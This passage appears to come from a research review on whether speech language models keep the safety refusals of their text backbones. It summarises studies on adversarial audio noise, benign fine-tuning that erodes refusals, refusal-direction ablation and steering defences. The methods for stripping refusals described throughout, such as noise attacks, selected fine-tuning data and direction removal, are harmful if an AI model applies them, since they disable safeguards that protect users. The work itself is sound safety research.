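Speech adaptation made all three models much safer. The judge also checked whether replies were relevant, and nearly all the safe ones were, so non-answers explain little of the improvement.

The two Mistral rows nearly isolate the effect of the backbone. The backbones have the same architecture and origin, but one gave safe replies 60 points more often than the other. After the same speech training, the difference was 2.8 points, or about ten recordings. So when the speech data contains safety examples, it hardly matters whether the backbone was already trained on any. The result doesn't show what happens when the speech developer adds none, which is the usual situation in open models.

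Flan-T5 and Mistral differed by 16 points after identical training, so the choice of text model still mattered, though not because of any earlier safety training. Flan-T5 is smaller and has a different architecture. The speech model built on it was much less helpful and may have learned to refuse more broadly.

The learned refusals were also easy to break. Peri and colleagues used the models' weights to compute faint noise for each recording. Adding this noise made the models answer more than 90% of the questions they had previously handled safely. The attack worked about equally well whether or not Mistral had been safety-tuned first.

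### Refusals over the course of speech training

In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the same speech-training recipe to the chat versions of four text models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They trained on about 637,000 spoken instructions, which they had filtered for safety, but they don't say whether the training set contained refusals. They saved each model at several points during training, gave it AdvBench requests as both text and speech, and counted refusals by searching for set phrases, as VoiceBench does.

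| Backbone and training | Typed, step 2,000 | Spoken, step 2,000 | Typed, step 10,000 | Spoken, step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, full | 96.7% | 77.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 88.1% | 32.2% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 98.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 98.9% |

As speech training went on, refusal rates held steady or rose slightly for typed requests and rose a lot for spoken ones. They should have fallen if speech training mainly destroyed refusals. By the end, the speech-input effect was less than 4 points in all three models. Even if the parents refused every typed request, the adaptation loss on AdvBench was at most 12 points for the small LoRA model and at most 1 point for the other two.

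The low refusal rates on spoken requests at the start probably reflect confusion, which phrase search doesn't distinguish from compliance. At step 2,000, the small LoRA model got 26% of spoken multiple-choice questions right, about chance with four options. As the model learned to understand speech, it also began to refuse spoken requests.

LLaMA-Omni, which refused only 11% of spoken AdvBench requests, was also built on a safety-trained text model, so the difference in refusals must come from the speech training. Its developers used about a third as many instructions and asked for very short replies, but neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

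### The experiment still missing for speech

No published study seems to have adapted the base and chat versions of one text model to speech with a fixed recipe and then measured refusals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity* (2024) did the first part, attaching the same Whisper encoder and the same kind of connector to frozen copies of base Llama 2, Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna. But it trained them only for transcription and measured only word errors. The chat models did slightly better. On clean recordings, Llama-2-Chat got 2.7% of words wrong, compared with 3.0% for base Llama 2.

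A suitable experiment could use Llama-3.1-8B, because Du and colleagues found that its chat version refuses far more AdvBench requests than its base version. It would need four parents:

- the base checkpoint
- the base checkpoint fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, with no harmful requests
- the base checkpoint fine-tuned on the same conversations plus a known set of refusals
- Meta's official chat version

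Unlike the official version, the second and third parents allow a controlled comparison because they differ only in safety data. Similarly, Kim and Kim worked from base models because developers don't disclose how they trained their chat models to refuse. A chat version also doesn't necessarily refuse reliably. In Kim and Kim's tests, the official Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful requests.

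Each parent would then get the same encoder, connector, prompt template and spoken instructions, which would contain no harmful requests or refusals. One set of models would have a frozen backbone and the other a trained one. Each condition needs at least three training runs, because a difference of a few points between two single runs may be chance. That makes 24 models. Xiang and colleagues needed about 384 GPU-hours for each of theirs, so at the same scale the whole experiment would take around 9,200 GPU-hours.

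The researchers should test the parent text models on typed requests, and the speech models on typed requests, typed requests with silent audio attached, and spoken requests. The test set should include harder requests than AdvBench's and harmless questions that look dangerous. Non-answers need their own category so that they aren't counted as refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that an untuned model got a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts in Hausa, but it was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless ones, and often it had failed to engage with the language.

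The main explanations predict different refusal rates for the speech model built on the third parent, the one with known refusals:

| Cause of weak refusals | Typed requests | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|
| Backbones that never refused | As high as its parent's | Nearly as high |
| Refusals lost in speech training | Well below its parent's | Low |
| Refusals that don't extend to speech | As high as its parent's | Low |

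The second parent provides the comparison. Let $P_2$ and $P_3$ be the second and third parents, $S_2$ and $S_3$ the speech models built on them, and $r$ the refusal rate. The share of the parent's advantage that survives speech adaptation is

$$k = \frac{r(S_3) - r(S_2)}{r(P_3) - r(P_2)}$$

If $k$ is close to 1, developers can get safer speech models by choosing safer text models. If it is close to 0, that choice makes little difference, and they have to add safety training themselves. Calculating $k$ the same way from the safe-reply rates of Peri and colleagues' two Mistral models gives about 0.05, but both models had safety examples in their speech data. The proposed experiment would leave such examples out, so $k$ could be much higher.

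### Harmless fine-tuning of models that refuse

The second design, which compares one model before and after further training, has been used on speech models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* started with three finished speech models that gave few harmful answers to spoken AdvBench requests. The researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA on harmless spoken questions, kept the audio encoders frozen, and repeated the test. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful, so garbled replies should not count as harmful answers.

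The main training set had about 6,000 factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. The researchers trained models on random portions of it and on the questions in it that were closest to harmful requests, measuring closeness by the meaning of the words, the sound of the recording or both.

| Speech model | Before | After a random quarter | After the most damaging selected portion |
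|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 87.12% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 32.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 37.69% |

These experiments compare each model with itself before and after further training, so the baseline is clear. Kimi-Audio gave 24 harmful answers out of 520 before training on about 1,500 harmless recordings and 453 afterward, an increase that a weak backbone can't explain.

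Fine-tuning weakened the models' refusals without causing a general breakdown. The researchers tested one version of each model with weakened refusals on spoken reasoning problems. The Kimi-Audio version, which gave harmful answers to 66% of AdvBench requests, scored 58.4%, down from 63.7% before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose slightly.

It is much harder to predict how many refusals a model will lose than whether it will lose any. When the researchers trained Kimi-Audio on the closest half of the data instead of the closest quarter, the rate rose only to 27.5%, and with the closest three quarters it rose only to 17%. When they added café noise to the quarter that had raised the rate most, the rate fell to 0.96%, lower than before training. The study gives one figure for each condition, so it is unclear how much a second training run would differ. The 87% is best read as proof that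 training on harmless audio can remove most of a model's refusals, not as an estimate of its usual effect.

Training on text can also do damage, sometimes more than training on audio. The researchers also trained two of the models on written transcripts of the same questions. With the quarter of questions closest in meaning, Audio Flamingo 3's rate rose to 20% after training on recordings but fell to 2% after training on transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after training on transcripts (16%) than on recordings (9%).

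These results show that a developer who adapts a safety-trained text model to speech can't count on harmless data to keep its refusals intact. But the models had already learned to take audio, so this doesn't show that their original speech adaptation removed any refusals. The results also don't directly apply to a model like Qwen-Audio-Chat, whose parent model may have refused little.

The refusals could be restored by putting a short written instruction to refuse harmful requests before the conversation. With this instruction, the Kimi-Audio version that had a 66% rate of harmful answers gave none on AdvBench, and the rates for the damaged versions of the other two models fell to 0% and 0.58%.

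## Whether the backbone's refusal mechanism survives inside the speech model

One written instruction restored nearly all the refusals that three speech models had lost after fine-tuning on harmless data. This suggests that the models could still refuse but no longer did so by default. But counting replies can't show what remains inside a network or whether it came from the parent text model, so some researchers look for the refusal mechanism itself and try switching it off.

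### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed how to find the part of these vectors that controls refusal. Du and colleagues later used the same technique to compare base and chat models.

The refusal direction is the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests, $r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual requests, such as their topics, so $r$ mainly contains what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack. Removing the direction takes away the part of each vector that points along it. If the direction were $(1, 0)$, the vector $(3, 4)$ would become $(0, 4)$. Adding $r$ to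 a harmless request's vector moves it toward the harmful requests by the distance between the two averages.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models fine-tuned for safety. Removing one direction from all layers made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to Gemma 7B to list the benefits of yoga. One of the 13 was Qwen-7B-Chat, which was built from the same base model as Qwen-Audio-Chat. Removing the direction raised its attack success rate on 159 harmful requests from 7.0% to 79.2%.

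Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, but that these directions share a large component, and removing it suppresses every kind of refusal.

### Removing the direction from speech models

Foo and Lee used this technique to find out whether refusals of spoken requests depend on the audio components or on the language model. They took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories and paired each with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request to write malware was paired with a question about how incident responders contain it. A synthetic voice read all the requests. In the main test, they computed the direction on ten categories and tested it on the other four, which included drugs and fraud, so that the direction could not depend on particular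 topics.

They measured the effect on the first token of the reply. Their refusal margin is, in simplified notation,

$$G = \log \frac{P(\text{reply opens with a refusal word})}{P(\text{reply opens with a compliance word})}$$

The refusal words include "I'm", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and the compliance words include "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". A positive margin means the model leans towards refusing.

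Arditi and colleagues had removed one direction from every layer at once. Foo and Lee removed it at one place at a time, using the direction they had computed there. These are their results for harmful requests to Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers:

| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Connector | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
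| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Before the removal, the average margin was 6.85, so a refusal word was about 940 times as likely as a compliance word. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin to −0.25, which made the two almost equally likely. Removing it at the connector changed the odds by about 1%, no more than when Foo and Lee removed random directions. Removing a 16-dimensional subspace there lowered the margin by only 0.14.

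The audio components still matter, because setting the encoder's output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7. They probably supply the content of the request, while the language model determines whether to refuse it. However, Foo and Lee tested only certain directions at the connector, so they can't rule out that the audio components carry a refusal signal in a more complicated form.

They also gave the same requests to the language model as text, bypassing the audio components, and computed a second direction from those. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 of the effect of removing the speech direction. The reverse transfer was weaker, with removal of the speech direction having 0.73 of the text direction's effect on typed requests. So in Qwen2.5-Omni, typed and spoken requests seem to trigger largely the same refusal mechanism.

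The recordings were word-for-word readings of the text, so the model may form something like an internal transcript and respond to that. But shared wording isn't the whole explanation, because when Foo and Lee reworded 47 of the requests before having them read aloud, removing a direction computed on other requests still had three quarters of its usual effect.

In four other speech models, the largest effects also came from the middle or later layers of the language model, and removing the direction at the connector did far less. But the same change in margin had very different effects on the replies:

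| Speech model | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral 3B | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio began with higher margins, and subtracting the change still leaves them well above zero. That may be why they kept refusing, although Foo and Lee measured the two columns in separate runs. For Audio Flamingo 3, they computed and tested the direction on the same 41 requests, so its −4.22 isn't comparable with the other figures.

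### How far to trust the −7.10

The harmless requests came from templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary commands, so the direction may partly reflect how a sentence is phrased. When Foo and Lee recomputed it with natural harmless questions from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, which was still much larger than the −0.03 at layer 8.

Another check makes the smaller figure harder to interpret. Foo and Lee computed eight directions that should be unrelated to refusal, using the difference between two sets of harmless requests. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but removing one of them changed it by 1.89, slightly more than removing the direction based on natural questions. They call this check ambiguous and describe their direction as linked to refusal, without claiming that it represents harmfulness.

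The margin also scores only the first token. In Qwen2.5-Omni, its sign matched a judge's verdict on the full reply in 81% of 180 cases, but in only 70% of those where the direction had been removed from a harmful request. All the speech was synthetic. The contrast between layer 16 and the connector held with three more synthetic voices, but nobody has tested it with human recordings.

### Inherited or learned later

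These experiments suggest that a speech model's refusals depend on its language model, but they don't show when the language model learned to refuse. Foo and Lee computed the text direction in Qwen2.5-Omni after Alibaba had adapted it to audio. If Alibaba had taught the model to refuse during that adaptation, the text direction could have transferred to speech just as well.

DeSTA2.5-Audio provides better evidence of inheritance because it uses a frozen language model. Layer 20 therefore still has Llama's original weights, and removing the direction there lowered the margin by 6.03. But the model also receives a written transcript of the recording, so its refusals may be little more than Llama's refusals of typed requests. Removing the direction turned none of these refusals into harmful answers, which suggests that they don't depend on it alone.

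The experiments also can't explain weak refusals in models such as SALMONN, SpeechGPT and Qwen-Audio-Chat, whose backbones had no safety training. Foo and Lee tested none of the three, and their method only works on a model that refuses often enough for a drop to be visible.

A more direct test of inheritance would be to compute the refusal direction in the parent checkpoint, using typed requests, and then remove it from the speech model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports a similar comparison one stage later. It tracks a direction from the finished speech model through further fine-tuning, which suppressed that direction in the late layers. If removing the parent's direction made the speech model refuse less, that would be good evidence that the speech model still uses its parent's mechanism. No change would be harder to interpret, because directions sometimes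 transfer between related text models only one way.

### Switching off SALMONN's LoRA correction

SALMONN allows a simpler test that needs no refusal direction. Tang and colleagues froze Vicuna's own weights, so a researcher can recover exactly Vicuna by setting the LoRA scaling factor $c$, which was 4 during training, to zero and typing a request without audio. The prompt format can stay the same because Tang and colleagues used the one Vicuna was trained with.

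The researcher could then type the same harmful requests at $c = 4$ and $c = 0$. The difference in refusal rates would be the adaptation loss.

It could also explain the earlier gap on typed questions, where the larger SALMONN gave harmful answers on 39% of attempts and Vicuna-13B on 21%. The two may have had different system prompts, but if the gap persisted between $c = 4$ and $c = 0$ with the same system prompt, the LoRA correction would have to be the cause.

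Testing intermediate values of $c$ would show whether refusals fade gradually or disappear suddenly at some value. Other abilities came back quite suddenly. Before the final stage of training, SALMONN could hardly write a story about a recording, but it began to do so when Tang and colleagues lowered $c$ to about 2.

The result would be harder to interpret with spoken requests, because the correction also helps Vicuna use the connector's vectors. Tang and colleagues removed the correction and measured perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty and rises as its predictions get worse. It rose from 1.1 to 5.7 for transcripts of speech and from 5 to 40 for descriptions of sounds. At $c = 0$, SALMONN might therefore fail to refuse a spoken request only because it couldn't make out the words.

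Nobody seems to have published this test for refusals. It wouldn't work on SpeechGPT. That model's training also ends with a LoRA correction, but earlier stages had already changed LLaMA's own weights.

### Recovering refusals from the backbone

If a speech model still has a working refusal mechanism that audio fails to trigger, a developer may be able to reactivate it without training. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses textual refusal directions to make image and video models refuse. It acknowledges that the method assumes the backbone contains such directions and may work less well if they are weak or absent.

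Work on images shows how much a developer can recover. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, noticed that adding any image to a typed request, even a blank one, shifts the model's internal vectors away from those for text alone. Their method, CMRM, estimates this shift and reverses it:

$$h^* = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

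$h_{\text{image}}$ is the vector for the request with its real image, $h_{\text{text}}$ for the request alone, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ for the request with a meaningless image. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table gives the share of unsafe replies to malicious typed requests paired with harmless images. The CMRM results use the version that estimates the shift separately for each request.

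| Image model | Request alone | With image | With image, after CMRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 1.91% | 61.53% | 3.15% |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.68% | 31.80% | 0.79% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13% | 57.09% | 1.46% |

All three models have Vicuna as their backbone, so a backbone can have refusals worth recovering even if nobody trained it for safety. Recovery depends on whether the finished model refuses typed requests. Liu and colleagues describe the first column as the backbone's safety, but they measured it on the finished image models, not on Vicuna itself. CMRM therefore undoes the effect of adding an image and can't be expected to restore refusals of typed requests that Vicuna lost during image training.

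A version for speech would suit LLaMA-Omni, which refuses nearly all typed AdvBench requests but few spoken ones. It would probably do little for SALMONN, which gives harmful answers about equally often to typed and spoken requests.

### Teaching a model that doesn't refuse

Yang, Qu and colleagues, who compared speech models with their backbones in 2024, tried to repair three generations of Qwen speech models in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025). They wanted to compute the average difference, inside each model, between harmful questions it refuses and harmless ones it answers. Qwen-Audio-Chat refused none of their spoken harmful questions, so they had to add a typed request to refuse before they could record its internal state during a refusal.

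So Qwen-Audio-Chat could write a refusal when told to, but it didn't connect refusing with harmful questions. Yang and colleagues taught it that connection by fine-tuning the language model with LoRA on 700 harmful spoken questions and 700 harmless rewrites. For example, they rewrote a question about teaching a dog to kill cats as one about teaching it to befriend them. The training moved the vectors for harmful questions along the difference and those for harmless questions in the opposite direction.

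| Before → after fine-tuning | Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, spoken question with typed prompt | 56.65% → 7.54% | 28.11% → 5.94% | 10.0% → 2.06% |
| Attack success, typed | 19.49% → 0.46% | 10.93% → 2.80% | 13.09% → 2.69% |
| Harmless questions refused | 1.14% → 2.51% | 1.31% → 2.06% | 1.66% → 2.17% |
| Helpfulness in audio chat, out of 10 | 6.03 → 5.43 | 6.86 → 6.83 | 5.59 → 5.53 |

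Qwen-Audio-Chat ended up nearly as safe as Qwen2-Audio, so training can make up for a weak starting point. It also lost more helpfulness than the other two models. Teaching refusals from scratch may explain the larger loss, but the three models differ in many ways besides their text backbones.

Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data can apparently help a model that refuses weakly but damage one that already refuses. Yang and colleagues trained each model on 1,400 questions with safe written replies. On spoken questions, this lowered Qwen-Audio-Chat's attack success rate from 56.65% to 24.86% but raised Qwen2.5-Omni's from 10% to 34%.

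Teaching also takes a fair amount of data. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the vector-moving method on Qwen2-Audio with only 100 examples and saw no improvement.

### Steering with a written refusal

Lin and colleagues instead propose SARSteer, which involves no training. They give the model harmful spoken questions with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." and take the difference between the average internal vectors in the two cases. They then remove the main directions along which harmless questions vary, so that the model won't refuse everything, and add a small multiple of what remains to the model's internal vectors as it answers.

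Steering reduced attack success on spoken FigStep questions from 51.6% to 10.8% for Qwen2-Audio, but only from 42.0% to 31.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 34.0% to 30.0% for Voxtral 3B. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful request in Foo and Lee's baseline test, so having a refusal mechanism doesn't guarantee that this kind of steering will strengthen it much.

Lin and colleagues argue that steering has to use text because directions computed from speech don't work. This seems to contradict Foo and Lee, but one of Lin and colleagues' two tests is weak evidence because they added the refusal direction in reverse (the harmless average minus the harmful average). On Arditi and colleagues' account, that should suppress refusals, and attack success did rise, to 84.0% for Qwen2-Audio. The other test is harder to reconcile with Foo and Lee. It used the difference between harmful spoken questions that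 the model refused and ones that it answered, which should have strengthened refusals, yet attack success rose to 90.8%.

They also tested Qwen2-Audio-Base, the version before instruction tuning. To check whether a model refuses the right requests, they used a balanced refusal rate, which is the average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it doesn't refuse. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 50%.

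| Spoken requests, before → after SARSteer | Qwen2-Audio-Base | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep, attack success | 62.80% → 15.20% | 51.60% → 10.80% |
| FigStep, balanced refusal rate | 48.60% → 58.20% | 70.20% → 79.95% |
| AdvBench, attack success | 51.15% → 15.77% | 2.88% → 0.58% |
| AdvBench, balanced refusal rate | 51.64% → 60.39% | 85.19% → 85.00% |

Steering prevented most of the base version's harmful answers but did little to make it refuse the right requests. Its balanced rate of 58.2% on FigStep means it refused harmful questions only about 16 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 60 points for the steered Qwen2-Audio.

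Before steering, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to half of the spoken AdvBench requests after audio pretraining, and to 3% after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. After audio pretraining alone, it also refused harmful and harmless requests about equally often. The later stages must therefore have either taught the model to refuse or extended its existing text refusals to speech. Giving Qwen2-Audio-Base and Qwen-7B the same requests as text would help to show which.
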